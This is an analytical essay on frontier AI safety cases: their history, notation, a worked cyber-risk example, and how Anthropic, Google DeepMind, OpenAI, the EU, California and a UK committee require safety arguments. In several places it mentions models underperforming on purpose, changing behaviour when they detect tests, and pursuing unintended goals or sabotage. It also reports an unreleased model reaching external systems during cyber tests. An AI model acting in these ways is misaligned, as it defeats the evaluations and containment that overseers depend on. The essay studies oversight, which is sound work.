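# Do safety case requirements keep frontier AI safety frameworks focused on substance?

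## Safety cases, frontier AI safety frameworks and checkbox compliance

A safety case is a reasoned argument, based on evidence, for believing that a particular system can be used safely enough for a particular purpose and in a particular setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to start up a reactor or put an aircraft into service. A reviewer then examines it, and a board or regulator decides. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) set out how developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) could use the same method. Their version keeps the traditional burden of proof, so a system is presumed unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

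The claim is what the writer asserts, and it must be something that could turn out to be false. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide from the firm behind one of the standard notations, gives the example "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation". The evidence is the data or results the writer relies on, such as a hardware reliability report. The argument is the writer's explanation of why the evidence supports the claim.

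Older assurance methods mostly omit the argument for why a system is safe. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) gives the example of guidelines for commercial aircraft software, which list 71 objectives for the most critical software. The committee that wrote them presumably had a reason for each objective, but the guidelines don't include it. An earlier edition let manufacturers use a different method if they could explain why the aircraft would still be safe, which was hard because the guidelines didn't explain this for their own methods. Such lists can still work well. As of 2015, Rushby knew of no serious aircraft incident that investigators had traced to software failing to meet its requirements. He worried about new kinds of system, for which a good record with older kinds is much weaker evidence.

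Safety cases began in British nuclear power, where designers started writing them after the Windscale accident of 1957 and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued more generally that whoever creates a risk should control it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods to industry. Offshore oil adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and they are now also used for defence, rail and some medical devices. According to Rushby, their purpose was to end a "check the box" mentality among operators and make them responsible for understanding their own hazards.

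Early safety cases were long narratives about a design, without an explicit argument. In the late 1970s, engineers preparing a British case for an American type of reactor could find no good way to fit its computerised shutdown system into such a narrative, so they began to require a stated argument from the evidence to the safety goal. Britain still regulates nuclear sites through safety cases. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for inspectors, a site licence obliges its holder to produce an adequate case for any operation that may affect safety.

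Safety case writers often draw the argument as a diagram, in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which dates from work at the University of York in the early 1990s, has six main elements: goals (the claims), strategies (the reasoning that breaks a goal into smaller ones), solutions (references to evidence), contexts, assumptions and justifications. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has only the three elements in its name. In practice, GSN users rely more on the structure of the diagram, while CAE users rely more on the text that justifies each step. Neither notation tests the reasoning. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument. It also defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", so a correctly drawn diagram can include statements that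 have no support.

### What a frontier AI safety framework contains

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

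Most of the frameworks start from capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. Microsoft's framework, for example, rates cyber risk as high once a model gives meaningful help to a "low-to-medium skilled actor" planning highly disruptive attacks. The developer then commits to testing whether a model is near a threshold and, if it is, to protecting the model from theft and limiting what users can get from it. The final part is a decision procedure, which covers who signs off and when work must stop. The frameworks vary a good deal. Nine of the twelve had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development, but only seven addressed how to test a model without underestimating it.

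A framework applies to all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system in one setting. A developer can use a safety case to prove that it followed its framework for a particular model. Buhl and colleagues think the case must also justify the framework, by explaining why a model that stays under the thresholds is safe enough to release. This is a demanding requirement, and Buhl, Hilton and colleagues concede in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an article for the UK government's AI Security Institute, that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system.

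### Process evidence, product evidence and paper safety

Process evidence shows that people carried out prescribed activities, for example that the team ran the tests, the reviewer was qualified and the committee met. Product evidence shows how the system behaves. Joyce, Millet and colleagues (2024), in *CERN LHC Machine Protection Assurance Case Argument*, make this distinction for a particle accelerator, where engineers can argue either from a technical understanding of how the design controls risk or from compliance with a standard. For software, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, see a large gap between following a good process and producing a dependable program. ASEMS, the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on safety and environmental management, accordingly classes "process followed" and staff competence as indirect evidence.

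A sound safety case needs process evidence as well as product evidence, because product evidence such as a test score is weak if the testers were careless.

Checkbox compliance means meeting a requirement by showing that steps were completed, without showing that the risk is acceptable. A safety case should make that harder, but safety cases can themselves become what safety engineers call "paper safety", documents that confirm a decision already taken and change nothing. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, lists the symptoms he found in British military safety cases when he led an accident inquiry. Consultants wrote them to a repetitive format for compliance reasons only, the conclusion tended to be the one the customer wanted, and auditors checked the process but not the substance. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling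 Arguments*, fear that AI developers could also produce paper safety if they write the argument without first doing the risk management.

### One release decision, written two ways

A hypothetical developer wants to sell online access to a new model that is well behind the leading systems. Its framework requires extra safeguards for release if the model gives novices serious help with attacks on computer networks. "Serious help" means raising a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting software flaws in critical infrastructure.

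The testers use capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden string of text. They set 40 puzzles on finding flaws and 40 on exploiting them. The pass mark, which two staff members estimated, is 15 in each set. The model solves 9 of the puzzles on finding flaws and 4 of those on exploiting them. The testing took two days, with one standard prompt and no extra tools. Nobody watched a novice use the model.

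As a record of completed steps, the decision looks like this:

1. The risk team listed network attacks as a risk under the framework: complete.
2. The evaluation team ran both approved puzzle sets: complete.
3. The model scored below the pass mark: yes (9 and 4, against 15).
4. An outside firm checked the evaluation report against the logs: complete.
5. The safety committee approved the release: complete.

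All five entries are true. Four are process evidence, and the third gives two scores but no reason to think that a score of 9 puzzles out of 40 indicates what a novice could do to a power company.

The developer can adapt its safety case from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). A template is a reusable argument structure that a developer fills in for a particular system. This one is for an "inability" argument, which claims that the model is safe to release because it cannot do the dangerous thing, even without safeguards. A developer with a stronger model would have to argue from its safeguards instead. In the much shorter version here, the top claim depends on subclaims A and E, and A depends on B, C and D.

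| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Stated assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top claim.** Selling access to this model poses no unacceptable risk of network attacks. | Every attack is either of a known kind or a novel kind, so deal with each in turn. | Subclaims A and E | Someone else has already decided how much risk is acceptable. |
| **A.** The model cannot raise a novice to apprentice level in known kinds of attack. | If it cannot help with the easiest dangerous attack, it is unlikely to help with harder ones. | Risk study with outside expert review; subclaims B, C and D | The study found the easiest attack, although some methods are secret. |
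| **B.** The puzzles and the pass mark are a fair stand-in for that attack. | The puzzles involve the same steps, and the pass mark separates novices from apprentices. | Two staff estimates | Nothing else about the puzzles matters. |
| **C.** The model falls short of the pass mark. | A model that fails alone will not help a novice to succeed. | Scores of 9 and 4; outside check of the logs | The automated test covers the ways a novice would use the model. |
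| **D.** The tests brought out the model's full ability. | Scores come out too low only if testers try too little or the model underperforms on purpose. | Test log: two days, one prompt, no tools | There is no third cause. |
| **E.** The developer will catch novel attacks before they do serious harm. | Staff watch for new attacks, reassess the model and withdraw it if necessary. | Monitoring plan, revision protocol, emergency protocol | Harm develops more slowly than the response. |

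The facts are the same as before, but the weak ones now appear next to the claims that depend on them. In row B, the meaning of the scores depends entirely on two people's guess. Goemans and colleagues would prefer an experiment in which novices and apprentices attempt the puzzles with only an internet search to help them, though they admit that volunteers in a study may not behave like real attackers. Row D is hardly better, because two days of testing with one prompt falls far short of Goemans and colleagues' most demanding standard, which involves several rounds of new prompts, added tools and further training on the task until extra effort stops improving the results.

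Row C has a different fault. The test does not match the risk, because the framework covers a person using the model and the testers measured the model alone. To find out how far a model lowers the skill an attacker needs, researchers run an uplift experiment, in which people attempt the task with the model's help. Automated tests are still useful for assessing another risk, that someone with technical skill builds an automated agent on top of the model. Nothing in the five-step record would lead a committee member to ask which of these two risks the scores apply to.

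The template also has a place for defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim, or the step from evidence to claim, might be wrong. One that applies to row B is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model performs badly on. Another, for row E, is that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product that is selling. Once a defeater is written down, the developer has to answer it or leave it visibly unanswered.

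Suppose the developer fixes all these problems by running the human experiments, testing for two months and hiring an outside body to choose the puzzles. The safety case would be much better, but it could still be wrong in ways that the format does little to reveal.

Some of the problems are in the last column. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that they give no evidence for the assumptions in rows B and D. The split in the top row is harmless, because an attack must be either known or novel. But "There is no third cause" is an empirical claim, and nothing prompts a reader who sees two causes addressed to look for another. The measure of harm is also narrow. It captures whether novices become more skilled, but a model could let them launch many more attacks without improving their skill. Goemans and colleagues list this as future work. They also note that each claim is all or nothing, so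 the reader cannot tell a nearly certain claim from one that is only likely.

Row E probably looks stronger than it is. Feakins and colleagues object that the original template attaches evidence to this claim without an argument connecting them. The invented case adds a sentence of argument, but all three pieces of evidence are documents about what the developer intends to do. They are process evidence, while the row ought to show whether the monitoring works. Their larger complaint is that the safety argument starts too late. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the argument. The invented case starts from a finished model, so nobody has to explain what went into the training data or whether a different choice there would have removed the hazard.

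A determined team could also fill in the whole table after the committee had made its decision, and the result would look much the same as a table that had changed the decision. Requiring a safety case may keep developers and regulators focused on the risk, or they may learn to complete the table as easily as they once ticked the five boxes.

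## What developers, codes and laws require

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each promised to write some kind of safety argument for their most capable models. The EU and California ask developers to disclose parts of their reasoning, and a committee of the British Parliament wants legislation that goes further. Most of the promises are voluntary, and some have changed several times in the past year. The promises also differ on whether the argument has to exist before the decision it supports, which matters a great deal for paper safety.

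### Anthropic's affirmative case

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of model capability and gave each one a set of required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The policy also required staff to evaluate models every three months, using tests fixed in advance, and to leave a margin for a sixfold increase in scale.

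Anthropic's (2026) page of policy updates lists four shortfalls from the first year. One round of evaluations finished three days late. Staff had replaced some placeholder tests named in the policy with tests they thought were better. The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. These lapses would all count equally on a checklist, even though weak testing can make a dangerous model look harmless, while the three-day delay gave the teams time to improve their work. Anthropic judged that none of the four posed more than minimal risk. It also concluded that the three-month deadline had pushed teams towards frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones.

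Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (15 October 2024) replaced the fixed tests with a requirement for an "affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds" (2026 changelog). Anthropic reasoned that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks, and that the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Under the new procedure, which borrowed from safety case methods, staff would gather the evidence into reports on capabilities and safeguards for colleagues and outside experts to comment on.

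By 2025 the policy required a second affirmative case, this time about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It applied once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, a threshold Anthropic called AI R&D-4. The company would then have to identify the most pressing misalignment risks and explain how it had "mitigated these risks to acceptable levels", as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong. That is close to a full safety case, because Anthropic would have had to defend a conclusion about risk as well as report test results.

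Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed the threshold. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. The duty to write an affirmative case about misalignment apparently never took effect, although the voluntary report addressed some of the same issues.

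### Anthropic's risk reports

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 24 February 2026, and its fourth revision, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Before version 3.0, Anthropic had to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that this requirement could backfire, because if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

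The policy therefore separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which now include making a safety argument. For example, a developer whose models could plausibly sabotage its work "should make a strong argument" that they will not do so in a way that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself, but it writes of the recommendations as a whole that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It prefers arguments to a fixed list of controls because it has found such lists too rigid for planning ahead. But developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and Anthropic thinks that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

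Anthropic commits to producing a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it argues how large the catastrophic risks from its models are. The report covers all publicly deployed models, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. For each way a model could cause a catastrophe, Anthropic has to present the evidence about the model's abilities and behaviour, describe the safeguards and how well they work, and assess the remaining risk. It then gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risk.

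The affirmative case about misalignment had to show that the risks were acceptable. In a Risk Report, Anthropic can conclude that the risk is high and still decide to go ahead, either because the benefits are large or because other developers' models would create much of the danger anyway. If the argument about other developers plays a major part, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Being allowed to go ahead despite a high risk may make the reports more honest, because their writers have less reason to hide the risk. It also means that no fixed level of risk would make the case for going ahead fail.

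Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, not with each new model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. If the jump in risk comes from a model it uses only internally, it has 30 days after recognising the jump to publish the analysis, and staff may have been using the model for weeks by then. The next Risk Report must discuss how Anthropic made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable, but an argument first written at that stage comes too late to inform the decision.

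Anthropic's staff comment on the draft report, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic "may" use their comments to improve the report but does not have to answer them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They pass the report and the internal comments to the board and the trust. At least 200 employees see the report without redactions, whereas all staff with regular clearance saw it before version 3.4 of the policy.

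Outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic decides when a model meets this definition, which it has revised twice since February.

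The rules for the reviewers are fairly strict. They may have no financial interest in Anthropic, the trust has to approve them, and they can publish their disagreements as long as they keep confidential details out. The timing is weaker, because executives have normally approved the report before it goes to the board, and Anthropic sends it to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board. It asks for their comments within 30 days. Anthropic hopes to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the trust consider the report.

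Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in only two cases. The first is when it has a highly capable model, no competitor is close to having one, and it lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind and Anthropic's protections are worse than theirs. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

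Under Anthropic's policy, a third party will check about once a year whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. This review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time and went to the right people without checking whether its conclusion was correct.

### Release decisions at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

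Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case" in its own Frontier Safety Framework. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of these levels. The case has to show how the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use, since such a model could do damage without being released.

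Internal groups approve Google's plans. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes a rule that groups such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council approve the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold. Such a council may well be more sceptical than the team that built the model, but it is part of a company that wants to release the model.

OpenAI has two frameworks. The Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The second, published on 28 May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU.

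The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, requires the company to justify in writing why a model's risks are acceptable. The justification must include the foreseeable conditions under which it "may no longer hold", so OpenAI has to name some possible defeaters in advance. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. It also treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, and it has sometimes assumed that a model crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. Such assumptions come close to applying the traditional burden of proof in a safety case.

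In practice, judgement determines how demanding the justification is. OpenAI describes dangerous abilities in tiers and decides whether a model has reached one through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Its internal Safety Advisory Group and outside experts contribute recommendations "as available and appropriate", which seems to make outside challenge optional.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

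The rules for release come too late for some risks, because a model can cause harm during training or testing. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also tightened the limits on what models could reach from its research systems.

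On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for future training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

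The procedure has six main steps, as described by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

1. The company completes a safety case before it starts or continues a frontier reinforcement learning run.
2. Another staff member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
3. The training team has to reply to the dissent report.
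4. Senior leaders review the safety case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run alone.
5. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can see the safety case. Auditors get enough access to verify what is in it.
6. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, such as a newly found security flaw, the company immediately starts its plan for pausing all the affected runs.

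The safety case has to cover three layers of protection. For training, staff review the data, adjust the graders that assign rewards, and repair tasks that a model could pass by cheating. They also track whether the model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. For containment, they strengthen the model's isolated environment, repeatedly attack it to find weaknesses, and store tamper-proof records of what the model did. For monitoring, they need a system that catches nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds.

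Some of this, such as a record that staff reviewed the training data, is process evidence. But a successful attack on the containment, or a model that acts differently when it detects a test, is product evidence, which could contradict the team's argument. Under the monitoring rule, the training run also pauses automatically, without any debate about the argument, if nobody acknowledges a priority alert by the deadline.

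On paper, the dissent report and the vetoes address well the problem Haddon-Cave criticised in military safety cases, where consultants supplied the conclusion the customer wanted. Someone is assigned to attack the argument, its writers must respond, and any one of several senior people can stop the run. OpenAI also makes the leaders in charge of a run personally responsible for its safety case and counts safety in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to want a sound argument, though it may also give them a reason to want one that will be approved.

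How well dissent reports work depends largely on whether staff feel free to write harsh ones. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni claim that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak openly. OpenAI had just dismissed all three from its safety and alignment staff, and Wang had co-led its safety cases programme. The letter presents only their side of the dispute, but if they are even partly right about this fear, the dissent reports could become a formality.

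Outsiders would find this hard to detect. OpenAI plans to publish the findings of its investigations into serious misalignment incidents, but Bu mentions no duty to publish the safety cases, the dissent reports or the replies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access to evaluate safety, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

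When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still implementing them internally and expected to revise them within weeks. The guidelines are voluntary, and OpenAI had not yet turned them into a formal framework.

### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers them a recognised way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but signatories must adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, meaning "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025).

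A signatory must also give the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report when it brings a model to market. In it, the developer explains in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and names the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. OpenAI's governance framework, which the company wrote partly to satisfy the code, uses nearly the same formula.

This is the closest that European rules come to requiring a safety case for frontier AI, but it is looser than the licensing regime for British nuclear sites. Under the code, the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them. The AI Office can question the reasoning, and the Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act, but a developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model.

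California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires less argument. It lets developers design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies powers to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policies. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

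Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer with a weak safety argument probably still complies if it follows its framework and summarises its risk assessment honestly.

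The law can still make a voluntary promise binding. OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework as the document it publishes under SB 53, so its promise to write down why a model's risks are acceptable is probably enforceable in California, even though the Act does not require that justification. Anthropic uses separate documents for its legal duties, so its promises about Risk Reports remain voluntary unless it repeats them there. Developers therefore have a reason to put their most demanding commitments outside the framework they publish for legal compliance, or to word them loosely.

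### The British proposal

Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute tests models, but it is not a regulator and relies on developers to cooperate. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that anyone will act when the institute's assessment differs from the developer's.

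The committee published its report on 18 November 2026, identifying ten gaps in the British rules and making recommendations for each. One gap is the absence of "safety-proof evidence before release". Such evidence would be of limited use unless several of the other gaps were also filled. Britain has no definition of acceptable risk that developers could argue they meet, no independent check on their safety claims, and no power to stop a deployment if the evidence is poor. The committee also found too few controls on training and on the use of models before release.

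If the government filled all these gaps, the result would be much more like the British system for nuclear sites, in which an operator argues that its site is safe and an official can reject the argument. The committee also wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm. These are only proposals, because a select committee can advise ministers but cannot make law.

### The requirements compared

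The table includes Anthropic's former duty to write an affirmative case about misalignment, because its replacement changed what the company had to show.

| Requirement | Status | Who writes the argument | What it must show | When it is due | Who may challenge it | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, affirmative case (2025) | Voluntary; replaced in February 2026 | Anthropic | It has reduced misalignment risks to acceptable levels | Once a model crosses AI R&D-4 | Staff and outside experts | More safeguards, with interim measures if they are not ready |
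| Anthropic, Risk Report (version 3.4) | Voluntary | Anthropic's specialists | The level of risk, and whether the benefits justify it | Every three to six months, with extra analyses for some models | Staff; outside reviewers in certain cases | Delay in certain competitive situations; otherwise executives decide |
| Google DeepMind, safety case review (2025) | Voluntary | Google DeepMind | It has reduced the risks to a manageable level | Before release at a critical capability level, and before some internal uses | Company governance bodies | The company withholds approval |
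| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Company document, probably enforceable under SB 53 | OpenAI | The risks are acceptable, and when that would stop being true | Before deployment | Safety Advisory Group; outside experts where appropriate | No deployment without more safeguards |
| OpenAI, training guidelines | Voluntary; partly an aspiration | OpenAI | Training, containment and monitoring keep the run safe | Before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues | A dissenting colleague, senior leaders and auditors | Any senior reviewer can veto the run; new problems trigger the pause plan |
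| EU code, Model Report | Voluntary to sign; the AI Act is binding | The developer | The systemic risks are acceptable, and when that would stop being true | When the model comes to market | AI Office | Questions from the AI Office; fines for breaking the Act |
| California, SB 53 | Binding | The developer | How it manages and assesses catastrophic risk | Framework published in advance; report with each new frontier model | Government bodies | Penalties for breaking the disclosure rules or its own framework |
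| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Proposal | The developer | The model is safe to release | Before release | Independent verifiers | A new power to restrict or halt deployment |

Developers have become more specific about who checks their reasoning. In an early edition of its comparison of safety frameworks, METR found that all three policies it covered expressed only an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Anthropic and OpenAI now specify who receives the argument and who can reject it.

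The strongest rules for challenging safety arguments are still the easiest to abandon. Only OpenAI's training guidelines explicitly require authors to answer an opponent before the work goes ahead, and OpenAI can change those guidelines whenever it likes. California's SB 53 lets the state punish a developer for failing to publish its framework, but it does not require anyone to argue against the framework's contents.

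## Theoretical reasons for and against requiring an argument

If a regulator's list of required steps leaves out a hazard, a developer can ignore that hazard and still comply. A safety case presumes the system unsafe, so a hazard that nobody has examined counts against release. Critics reply that people who have to argue that something is safe will usually find an argument, whether or not it is safe.

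### The burden of proof and the choice of method

The burden of arguing that a system is safe falls on developers partly because they know more. Buhl and colleagues point out that AI expertise is concentrated in the companies, and that some of it would be hard to pass on even if the law required them to share information. For British military aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* likewise places the onus on the operator, "who understands the system". But this knowledge also puts developers in the best position to hide a system's weaknesses.

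The burden depends on the standard of proof. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if an event killing at least 1,000 people has a yearly probability of one in ten million or more. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over the whole deployment. For a one-year deployment, that is 10,000 times as permissive. Neither figure is proposed as a legal limit, but a developer could meet one and fail the other with the same evidence.

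A safety case requirement sets the goal and lets the developer choose how to meet it. Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument a developer could make. The AI system may be unable to cause a catastrophe (inability), be prevented from causing one by external measures (control), or be able to cause one but not do so (trustworthiness), or another AI system that has earned trust may judge it safe (deference). A rule that requires capability tests, such as the hacking puzzles in the network-attack example, suits only the inability argument and is no help once a model can solve the puzzles.

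Buhl and colleagues admit that this freedom has drawbacks. Rules are usually public and short, so outsiders can check whether a regulator is applying them properly, whereas a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret. Rules also give developers more certainty and often cost them less. Rules have loopholes, but a lenient reviewer may accept a poor safety case, so Buhl and colleagues cannot say which approach is easier to game. They still favour safety cases for frontier AI because the technology changes quickly, experts disagree about which precautions work, and only a few well-funded companies would have to comply.

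Regulators could combine safety arguments with fixed rules. Clymer and colleagues suggest turning arguments into fixed standards where possible, with the reasoning attached. Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case should change with the system, and that turning it into fixed rules defeats its purpose. Their objection seems too strong for well-understood risks. A rule published with its reasons would avoid the fault Rushby found in the aircraft software guidelines, because a developer could see when the reasons no longer applied.

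The third advantage of a written argument is that it gives reviewers specific claims to challenge. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) expands the part of the network-attack template that deals with novel attacks. Its hypothetical developer claims that it can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days, allowing one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. The total is right only if no time passes between the stages, so the developer has to state that as a separate claim. A reviewer can then test that claim by asking, for example, whether revision would start immediately if the attack were detected on a Friday evening.

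### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who works on system safety, thinks the safety case format itself encourages bad reasoning. In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she writes that there is "always a way to argue that something is safe". People trying to prove a system safe will concentrate on the evidence that it is, and interpret ambiguous evidence in their favour. She concludes that regulators should not certify systems on the basis of an argument for safety.

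Psychologists distinguish between reasoning to find the right answer and reasoning to reach a particular answer. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to reason in the second way when they write safety cases for their own products. They could do so without intending to deceive, for instance in their choice of puzzles. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

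The bias may also spread to the reviewer. A regulator who reads a well-organised argument for safety may adopt its writers' view of the system, and check their reasoning without considering hazards they left out. The argument's structure makes the stated claims easier to attack, but it could also draw attention away from those missing hazards.

Leveson (2014), who prefers to make developers follow a specific process, argued on the System Safety mailing list that a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because nobody has to select what to show the regulator. This is only partly convincing, because a process removes the developer's discretion only where it specifies every choice that matters, which is hard to do for a new technology. In the five-step record, for example, every entry was true although the testing behind it was weak.

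Other engineers on the list doubted that safety cases were worse than the alternatives. Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, engineers who assess civil aviation designs do not suffer badly from it. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another message to the list, reported that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, with no sign of systematic bias. These are experienced people's impressions, and nobody in the exchange had measured the bias under either system.

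Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, take confirmation bias seriously in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), but reject some other criticisms as resting on false premises. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) replies to Leveson that a good safety case also has to examine why the system may be unsafe. That reply describes what a good author would do, but does not explain why an author who wants approval would look hard for reasons to withhold it.

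Requiring an argument could also divert effort from safety work. The MIT Energy Initiative's page on risk management in the oil and gas industry describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to make the system safe. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

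### Arguments written after development

Feakins and colleagues complain that safety arguments start too late. This complaint also applies to Clymer and colleagues, who focus on decisions about deployment, although they say that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training. A developer that starts its argument late can report only that it tested the finished product and found no problem.

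Starting the safety analysis earlier gives the developer more options. Safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, and if they cannot, they make it less likely or less severe. A developer who worries about biological weapons could remove relevant material from the training data, then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then restrict who can use it. If the analysis begins with a finished model, removing the material would mean training the model again. The developer will be reluctant to do that and will tend to argue in the safety case that refusals and restrictions are enough.

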